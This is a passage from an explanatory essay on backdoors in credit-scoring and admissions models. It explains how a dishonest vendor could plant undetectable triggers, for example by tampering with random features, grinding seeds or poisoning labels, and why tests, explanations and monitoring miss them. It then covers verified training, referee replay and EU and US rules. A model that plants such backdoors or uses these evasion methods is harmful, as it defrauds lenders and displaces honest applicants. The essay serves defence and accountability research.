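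This assumption suits a trainer whose backdoor must work for whichever customer turns up. It suits a blacklist less well, because the trainer may pick an unusual victim whose correct decision is hard to predict from other cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the attacker picks the input and the data come from nature.

With unlimited computation, the best achievable confidence is

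$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. For linear classifiers with 100 fields, it is 101.

The defender wins by predicting what the clean function would have answered. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses only these examples to predict the answer for the input being checked. The chance that a sample this small includes a corrupted input is at most about one in five. The defender repeats the process with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer. For the linear classifiers, if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million,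 each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With 2,000 repetitions, the chance of a wrong verdict is provably at most about 0.15%, but this takes 400 million random applications, far more than most banks have.

The general prediction method takes exponential time, but if $\mathcal F$ has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least for programs with access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently. The class is still easy to defend, because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose.

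If the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function to get $f$. To make the backdoored version $f^*$, they remove from the function's key the information that reveals its value at the activated input $x^*$, write the opposite value into the program, and obfuscate the result. Without the removed information, the correct value at $x^*$ looks like a random bit, so the defender can't tell that the stored value is wrong. This is worse for a client than a model that only passes inspection, because even someone who has both the model and the activated input can't tell that anything is wrong.

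Decision trees, which many lenders prefer, allow a much faster defence if the inputs are uniformly random yes-or-no answers. A tree checks one answer at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision, and the defender rejects any input that needs too many checks. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and a backdoor that affects one input in $2^{40}$. If the trigger $x^*$ needs $a$ checks in the clean tree and $b$ in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. The chance that a random input needs 20 or more checks in the clean tree is at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or 0.1%, so the trigger almost always needs at least 20 in the backdoored tree. Rejecting inputs that reach 20 checks catches it and stops at most one ordinary applicant in a thousand.

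A lender can't rely on these figures, because real applicants are not uniformly distributed and commercial models such as XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even with non-uniform inputs.

### Recovering a trigger planted through false labels

Learning also helps the client when an attacker has poisoned the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't use false labels to plant a trigger rule that only they can work out. The attacker plants the rule by training a model on labelled examples to recognise triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's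 training can't plant it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors.

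The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, for instance from investigating an incident. In the census experiment, 520 of about 26,000 records were poisoned, so a bank in the same position would need about 520 records known to contain the trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover secrets that enter through the weights or the random numbers, so it doesn't conflict with the signature-based and white-box undetectable backdoors.

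### Detecting an attack and answering correctly

A defender can flag a manipulated input or try to answer it correctly anyway. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that for classification, if one is possible, so is the other. Answering correctly makes detection possible because the defender can compare the correct category with the model's answer, and any disagreement reveals an error. In generative tasks, such as writing text, two different answers may both be valid, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the model made an error. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a generative task for which a defender can answer correctly but can't detect the attack.

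In this setting the defender trains the model honestly and an outsider attacks it later. The equivalence is therefore consistent with the existence of undetectable backdoors, where the trainer is the attacker and the client tries to detect tampering in the model itself. The equivalence applies to a bank that trains its own model or has already removed any backdoor.

An October 2026 revision of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, by Gluch, Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss, shows that at least one of two things is true for every classification task that is easy enough to learn. Either a single attack fools every defender whose resources are below roughly the square root of the attacker's, or some defence withstands every attacker whose resources are below roughly the square root of the defender's. For example, if the stronger side uses circuits of a trillion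 gates, the weaker side has fewer than a million.

The guarantees behind this result are loose. At one setting in the paper, the attack has to cause errors on only 10% of inputs. The defence may get 25% of the attacked inputs wrong. It may also fail on most of them, as long as it flags attacks at a rate that differs from normal by 0.005 percentage points. A bank would need hundreds of millions of inputs to notice that difference.

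For generative tasks, Gluch and colleagues prove that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where every fixed model of limited size fails. Smoothing is a mild version of this, since the client runs the model many times for each application. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether there is also a classification task with neither an attack that fools all defenders nor a fixed defence when the stronger side's advantage is less than quadratic.

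## Proving that a model was trained honestly

The defences that work on a finished model either reduce accuracy or depend on strong assumptions about the data. A client can instead demand evidence of how the model was trained. In verifiable delegation, a powerful but untrusted machine carries out a long computation and returns the result with a proof. Checking the proof should take much less work than repeating the computation.

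### From commitment to proof

The method relies on commitments. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, for instance by publishing a hash of the value together with some random padding. Snoogle and the bank would proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a training program, Train, with all its settings.
2. Snoogle commits to the data $D$. If the data came from the bank, the bank checks that the commitment matches.
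3. They fix the random numbers $R$ that the program will use.
4. Snoogle runs the training and commits to the resulting model $M$.
5. Snoogle proves that the committed values satisfy $M = \mathrm{Train}(D; R)$.
6. The bank checks the proof, and checks that the model it received is the committed one.

The proof is sound if no efficient trainer has more than a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. If it is also zero-knowledge, Snoogle can keep the weights or another lender's data secret.

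Checking a training run can take less computation than repeating it because training consists largely of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$ in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product $C$, the bank can draw a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ for almost every $r$. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate check of this kind, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one random point.

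### Certifying the random numbers

The proof has to cover where the randomness $R$ came from, as well as show that training on the data $D$ with $R$ produces the model $M$. Otherwise, a model with the backdoor for random Fourier features would pass, because its trainer tampers only with $R$, and any set of frequency vectors could have been drawn from a Gaussian. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to include the source of $R$ in the proof.

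The simplest method is for the client to supply the random numbers. The bank sends a short seed, and a standard generator expands it into the 76,800 frequency values needed for a model with 1,200 features and 64 fields. The bank has to specify the generator, since Snoogle could otherwise propose one that produces the hidden pattern, and make sure the seed gives the same numbers on all hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. It solves this by computing the $i$-th number directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on how the work is divided. Client-supplied numbers protect the bank but not people who distrust the bank, such as applicants or other lenders using the same model. A bank that sent raw vectors instead of a seed could plant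 its own backdoor.

Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it properly sampled the random numbers used in training. Testing the numbers can't establish this, so the proof has to show that they came from a source the trainer doesn't control. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses a public source of timestamped random bits to set the order of the training examples. A client worried about backdoors would need the starting weights to be set this way too. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives the seed by hashing the latest block of a blockchain together with the trainer's identity, so a training run prepared in advance fails the check.

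If the bank chose the generator, Snoogle could not plant this particular backdoor even if it picked the seed itself. An honestly generated frequency vector comes within 0.1 of fitting a given key about 20% of the time, so the chance that all 1,200 fit is $0.2^{1200}$, or about $10^{-839}$. That is too small for Snoogle to find such a set by trying different seeds.

Goldwasser and colleagues' last suggestion is that several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate the numbers by a coin-flipping protocol, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. With two parties it works like this:

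1. Snoogle picks a random string $a$, say 10110010, and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank picks a random string $b$, say 01101100, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals $a$ and the padding, and the bank checks them against the commitment.
4. Both use $a \oplus b$, which has a 1 wherever the strings differ: 11011110.

The bank can't choose $b$ based on $a$, because the commitment hides $a$. Snoogle can't change $a$ after seeing $b$, because the commitment binds Snoogle to it. So the result is random if at least one party chose honestly. With more servers, they all commit to their strings before any of them reveals one, and then they combine all the strings.

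The last party to reveal its string sees the result before anyone else and can cheat by pretending that its machine crashed. If the others then start again, a party that wants a particular bit to be 1 gets a 1 three times in four instead of half the time. The bank could treat a refusal to reveal as a breach of contract. If most of the servers are honest, they can also hold shares of each other's strings and reconstruct a missing one.

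### Repeating the run until it comes out right

A dishonest trainer can also cheat without a hidden pattern if it can choose the random seed. Suppose 5% of honestly trained models would approve a borderline applicant for a loan. Snoogle would need 20 training runs on average to find one of these models, and 90 runs would give it a 99% chance of success. Each run follows the program exactly, so the proof for the run it chooses is valid.

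A certified seed stops Snoogle from retraining until it gets the model it wants only if Snoogle has already committed to the data and the settings. Otherwise it can drop one record or adjust the learning rate slightly, and train again with the same seed. If the seed comes from a blockchain that produces a new block every few minutes, the contract has to name the block in advance, because each block provides a new seed.

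But honest trainers also repeat runs, because they try many settings and keep the best. A client who wants to allow this can make the search part of Train, with a fixed rule for choosing which model to keep. The proof then has to cover every run, including the discarded ones.

### What a proof of training costs

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long and often randomised, and each step depends on the ones before. Early work mostly covered simple models such as logistic regression. A 2024 system called Kaizen extended proofs to small image networks, and Liao and colleagues extended them to LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. For credit data, the closest work is *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues,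 2026), a proof system for XGBoost written partly at JPMorgan. The Kaizen figure below comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the LoRA figure from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete XGBoost training run | 100 trees on records of credit-card defaults | 22 minutes on a fast local network, 38 on a slower one |
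| One training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| One LoRA fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| The finished model's score on chosen texts | A language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

At 15 minutes a step, proving 10,000 training steps would take 104 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step, or nearly two days for 10,000 steps. It also reports that a laptop can check the combined proof in only 0.13 seconds.

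The system in the last row of the table, which Liang and colleagues call a proof of training, proves only how well the finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. An undetectable backdoor leaves those scores intact, so a backdoored model would pass.

The XGBoost result is more useful to a lender. Melissaris and colleagues treat training as a deterministic function of the data, which leaves no random numbers to tamper with. Their proof checks that every split in the finished trees was the best available, without rebuilding the trees, and it can check many trees in parallel. Proofs of this kind use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In earlier systems, a cheating trainer could exploit the wrap-around to pass off an inferior split as the best one, and the new proof prevents this.

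But checking this proof takes at least as much work as repeating the training. The client's computer has to take part throughout, and the two sides exchange 61 gigabytes. A bank that has the data, about 30,000 records with 23 fields, could train 100 trees itself in less than a minute. The proof is useful only when the provider won't show the bank the data or the model.

### Re-running the training with a referee

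Re-executing part of the training takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they agree. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power finds out who cheated.

In a training run of 8,000 steps, each provider sends the referee hashes of its model at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first disagreement, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers re-run those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and a third round narrows it to one. The providers then compare hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation on which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. In total, each provider repeats about 5% of the training.

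The referee always accepts the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, no dispute arises and the client gets a bad model. The client also has to specify the initial weights and the data, because otherwise two honest providers would produce different models.

They could produce different models anyway, because chips round differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

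$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001.$$

The exact answer is 0.002, but NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0, because rounding can erase small terms when they are added to large ones. Over a long training run, such differences lead to different weights, and a referee would accuse an honest provider of cheating.

One response is to tolerate small differences. *TAO* (2025) accepts results within error limits calibrated for each operation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, rejects this approach because a trainer can use the allowance at every step to move the model in a chosen direction. An allowance of one millionth per step adds up to 0.01 over 10,000 steps. Tolerance may be enough to catch a provider who skips work, but a client who fears a backdoor has good reason to require results that match bit for bit.

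Several systems can now reproduce training arithmetic exactly on different chips. Arun and colleagues force every chip to add numbers in the same order, which made training a billion-parameter language model take 67% longer on one chip and 374% longer on another. Badash and colleagues don't change how the trainer's chip computes. They reproduce its matrix arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which chip was used. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that order doesn't matter if a computer adds exactly and rounds once at the end. With 4-bit numbers, standard hardware already adds exactly most of the time, and the method recomputes the results it can't certify. In 200-step tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical bits. On larger inputs, the method made training steps take 12% to 61% longer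 across three models.

The largest demonstration is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained for about a month on 48 chips. Anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Training cost about five times as much as with optimised software. Donaghy and colleagues argue that such a run makes backdoors from undisclosed data detectable. This is true if auditors replay the affected steps, but the run had roughly 85,000 steps, and a few poisoned examples could all fit into one. Someone who replays 850 random steps has a 1% chance of checking that one, so the plan is for many volunteers to replay the whole run between them.

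The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) needs only one trainer. The trainer's computer records a fingerprint of the model at every step while the system replays random steps to check them. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. If the system replays 1% of steps, a trainer who falsifies 500 has a 0.7% chance of going undetected, but one who falsifies a single step usually succeeds. Replaying steps also misses tampering with the starting weights, because that falsifies no step. The verifier has a copy of the initial state, but that doesn't help unless someone also certifies how the trainer drew it.

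### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the loaded software with a key that traces to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends from the processor to the graphics chips that do most of the training.

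When only the main processor has a sealed area, training a model entirely inside it is often impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the random numbers, the optimiser and the model inside the sealed area. The sealed program sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics chip and spot-checks the results. This would suit the bank because the hardware could draw the starting weights and sign them.

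The client has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security. The signature identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code. Unless the hardware records every time the program starts, Snoogle can run the sealed program repeatedly and deliver the model it prefers.

### When the provider also supplies the expertise

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable delegation works only when the client specifies the training and uses the provider just for computation. They say the problem is considerably harder when the provider also contributes expertise, and they leave that case open.

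If Snoogle collects the data, it can poison a few per cent of the records and prove truthfully that it trained on them. If it designs the network, it can include a table of "recommended" frequency vectors in the architecture, much as Dual EC came with a recommended point $Q$, and the proof will confirm that it used the table. If it starts from a pre-trained model, a proof like Liao and colleagues' covers only the added matrices, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the frozen weights. Certifying the base model would require a proof of its entire original training.

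A provider may also want to keep its expertise secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a zero-knowledge proof of training can hide the data but not the training procedure, because the client needs the procedure to check the proof.

A bank that can specify the data, program and random seed for an ordinary credit model can usually train it itself. It is more likely to need outside help with a large model for reading essays or documents, but the provider will normally start from a pre-trained model whose training nobody has certified.

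## What audits and laws require of lenders and universities

Most lenders and universities can't verify how a vendor trained its model. They test the finished model, monitor its decisions and let staff overrule it. The undetectability theorems show that some of these checks must miss a backdoor, but they don't cover checks of applications that someone has altered with the backdoor's key, or checks that use evidence from outside the model.

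### Tests of the model alone

Most audit tests are efficient procedures that examine a model without the backdoor key. If one of them gave noticeably different results for backdoored and honestly trained models, it would be the kind of detector the proofs rule out.

Held-out accuracy is the simplest case, because an undetectable backdoor leaves the error rate practically unchanged.

Fairness tests compare approval or error rates between groups, such as men and women. A backdoored model passes them whenever an honestly trained one would. Some auditors also change only the applicant's sex in a test application and see whether the decision changes, but this edit doesn't produce the valid signature needed to trigger a signature-based backdoor. Selling approvals can still introduce bias, depending on who the customers are. Suppose two groups of 50,000 applicants each have an approval rate of 60%,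 and Snoogle sells 500 approvals, all within one group. That group's rate rises to 61%. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 between the two rates is a warning sign, but the ratio here is 0.98, so the sales wouldn't be flagged.

Stress tests run the model on unusual data, such as a simulated recession in which every income falls by 10%, or thousands of small random changes. A model with an undetectable backdoor passes these tests too. So does a model with a simpler backdoor triggered by a 40-bit checksum, because finding the trigger by brute force takes far more queries than an ordinary stress test makes. A more sophisticated search for weak spots will find adversarial examples even in many models that have not been tampered with, so finding some is poor evidence of tampering.

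Reading the code and weights is the most useful of these tests for a lender. A careful reader can find the checksums and authentication codes that fit on a short loan form, but not white-box undetectable backdoors. The lender can do this only if its contract gives it access to the model.

### Explanations and human review

Explanation software typically varies the fields of an application and records how the score changes. It gives the same reasons for a backdoored model's ordinary refusals as it would for those of a model without a backdoor, because none of the variations contains the trigger.

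The theorems no longer guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden once the software examines an altered application. Suppose an attacker has changed a victim's form so that the model refuses it. With the signature-based backdoor, changing any signed field makes the signature invalid, and the model approves the application again. The software would then find every signed field decisive, down to the last digit of the loan amount. With the backdoor for random Fourier features, the altered application's score is roughly the negative of the original, as it is for all similar applications. This reverses each field's effect, so if a higher income helped the victim before, it now counts against them.

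A loan officer who saw either explanation would suspect a fault. But lenders often turn the few largest factors into stock phrases about income or debt, and the resulting notice looks ordinary.

Lenders explain refusals, not approvals, so these explanations don't expose approvals bought through a backdoor. Human review also tends to miss them, because applicants don't ask a bank to reconsider an approval and staff tend to concentrate on borderline cases. Reviewing random approvals helps a little. If 1,000 approvals are bought and the bank reviews a random 1% of all approvals, about ten of the bought ones reach a reviewer. Each looks like a weak applicant with a good score, but so do the mistakes of a model without a backdoor.

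### Checks that the theorems don't cover

Monitoring live decisions could reveal a backdoor, because the data include every altered application. But banks monitor summary statistics. For example, they sort incomes and loan amounts into bands and check whether the share of applicants in each band has shifted. Changing the last few binary digits of an amount hardly ever moves it into another band. Defaults may rise, but only months later. Individual records are more informative, especially if the bank re-runs stored applications with rounded amounts.

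Document checks can stop a backdoor without detecting it. If a bank replaces declared figures with documented ones and rounds the rest before entering them into the model, a trigger in the low-order digits won't reach the model. Universities have no comparable way to remove a trigger from an essay.

A second model, trained independently by someone else, helps with both kinds of application. The auditor has to compare the two models on live applications, because a comparison on test data the auditor chose would again miss the backdoor. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year, and two models without backdoors would disagree on 6% of them, half in each direction. Snoogle's customers altered 1,000 of the applications, and the second model refuses 900 of these. Snoogle's model then approves about 3,900 applicants whom the second would refuse, and 23% of them paid for the approval,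 compared with 1% of all applicants. A reviewer who starts with this group has a far better chance of noticing a pattern. The bank could also require both models to approve, which would block 900 of the 1,000 bought loans but also about 3,000 ordinary ones.

The second model is useful only if it is independent of the first. Two vendors who fine-tune the same pre-trained model could both pass on any backdoor it contains.

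### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or determine admission to schools and universities. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight. Article 15 also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of these requirements applies yet to lending or admissions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education and credit assessment among the uses affected. A system already on the market by the new date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its vendor may keep selling copies. Systems intended for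 public authorities, which may include some state universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A backdoored credit model that Snoogle starts selling in 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules as long as Snoogle doesn't significantly change its design.

Article 15 comes closer than any other rule discussed here to addressing backdoors. SOCRadar, a security company, quotes it as requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article calls for countermeasures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, as does a draft standard described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

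The term "third parties" fits Snoogle badly. Its customers are third parties when they use the backdoor, but if Snoogle is the provider, Snoogle itself has the duty to prevent this. Snoogle also assesses its own compliance. According to the European Union, the only high-risk uses of this type that currently involve an outside assessor are biometric ones, such as recognising people by their faces. Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after the sale, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so Snoogle would be monitoring a system in which it had planted a backdoor. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in Article 15 before the postponement.

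The Act requires providers to manage the quality of their training data and document how they trained the system. This could expose careless data poisoning, but not tampering with the random numbers. The Act does not require that the client choose the random numbers or that anyone prove the training followed the documentation.

### Bank guidance and credit law in the United States

US bank regulators rely on guidance, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators revised on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces a 2011 framework and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning classifiers but not generative AI, so it would apply to Snoogle's loan model but probably not to a language model that reads applicants' letters. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance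 for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded 1997 instructions on examining credit-scoring models. They plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

In the guidance's section on vendor models, the regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, and the bank should compare its outputs with later outcomes. The regulators also mention benchmarking against other models, which is the most promising of these checks if the bank does it on live applications. They consider that a developer may make mistakes or have a conflict of interest, but they don't discuss sabotage.

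Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring this advice, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Two of the three regulators have adopted a rule that focuses enforcement on material financial risks, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). A backdoor might not pose a material risk. If Snoogle's 1,000 customers borrow $15,000 each and 30% of them default, a bank with $30 billion in assets loses at most $4.5 million of principal, or 0.015% of its assets.

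The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its commentary on Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application, and that these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusals by AI and complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, but the regulation remains binding. If an attacker has triggered a refusal, any stock reason the lender gives is false. Regulation B excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic and clerical errors when the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them, but it is unclear whether a vendor's hidden backdoor would qualify.

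Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, long enough for many bad loans to default. These records give a bank much of what it needs to search for altered applications, if it also keeps the exact values the model received. The AI Act's general minimum for logs is only six months, though financial rules may require banks to keep theirs longer.

Federal law now gives lenders less reason to run fairness tests. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* reports that the agency removed the "effects test" from Regulation B on April 22, 2026. Under that test, a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that such claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state laws. Lenders who stop testing lose little protection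 against backdoors, which these tests don't find, but they have one less reason to keep detailed records of who was approved.

US universities have no equivalent of the bank guidance and no general federal duty to explain a rejection. Colorado will regulate automated decisions in both lending and education from January 1, 2027 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). Its original 2024 law would have required organisations to run risk-management programmes for high-risk systems. The replacement focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The records could help an investigator, but the notices and reviews mainly help people who were refused.

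### Who answers for a vendor's backdoor

Under the AI Act, the bank's duties depend on how it bought the model. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that orders a custom classifier and uses it under its own name is therefore the provider, and Snoogle is its supplier. The bank must secure the model against a flaw it may be unable to find, although the Act's phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue that reasonable precautions are enough. If the bank instead buys a finished product under Snoogle's brand, Snoogle is the provider. The bank is then only a deployer, which must follow the instructions, assign staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

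Suppliers must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments let authorities fine suppliers that don't up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A bank could use these rules to demand the model's weights and training records.

In the United States, the lender answers to its applicants and supervisors. Under guidance on third-party relationships that bank regulators issued in June 2023, a bank that outsources a task is still responsible for doing it safely and legally. FedFin (2022), a policy analysis firm, summarised one of the withdrawn CFPB circulars as holding lenders responsible for refusal notices even when third parties supply their models. Withdrawing the circular didn't move that duty to vendors, because Regulation B is addressed to creditors.

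Snoogle would still have committed fraud, and the bank could sue it for breach of contract, but either would be hard to prove. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, a court that ordered Snoogle to produce its training records might learn nothing. The bank would need a leaked key, a witness or altered applications from its own files.

A good contract can make the proof easier. The bank can require Snoogle to use a standard architecture with no extra code, hand over the weights, train with a random seed the bank supplies, and keep everything needed to repeat the run on the same kind of hardware. If the repeat run produces different weights, Snoogle has to explain the difference, and the bank doesn't have to find the backdoor first.

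Applicants are in a weaker position because they have no contract with Snoogle. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a refused loan.

### Verified training or ordinary fraud controls

None of these rules requires a lender or university to control the training of a model it buys. Goldwasser and colleagues called their theorems "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning". They concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. One could go further and argue that an institution should let a model decide on loans or university places only if it trained the model or verified its training. The institution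 chooses the vendor, but others bear much of the harm. For example, university places are limited, so when someone buys one through a backdoor, another applicant loses theirs.

The opposing view is that the attack adds little to the fraud lenders already face. Snoogle depends on its customers' silence, and an applicant who wants an undeserved loan can more easily lie about their income. Lenders can defend against the attack with document checks, rounding and a second model without knowing any cryptography, and nobody has publicly documented a real case. Training in-house also doesn't remove the risk, because a bank employee could plant the same backdoor.

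For ordinary loan forms, the second view is more convincing if the lender applies those controls and doesn't just rely on a validation report. A strict rule would not burden lenders much there anyway, since a bank can train a conventional credit model itself and use outside models only for comparison.

The first view is stronger where a model reads essays or long documents, because rounding and document checks don't work there. But verified training is also hardest to get for these models, because they are usually built on pre-trained models that haven't been certified. A university can depend less on such a model by having staff read and grade each essay before they see the model's score. Staff can then use the score to find disagreements, and a score bought through a backdoor doesn't influence their first reading.
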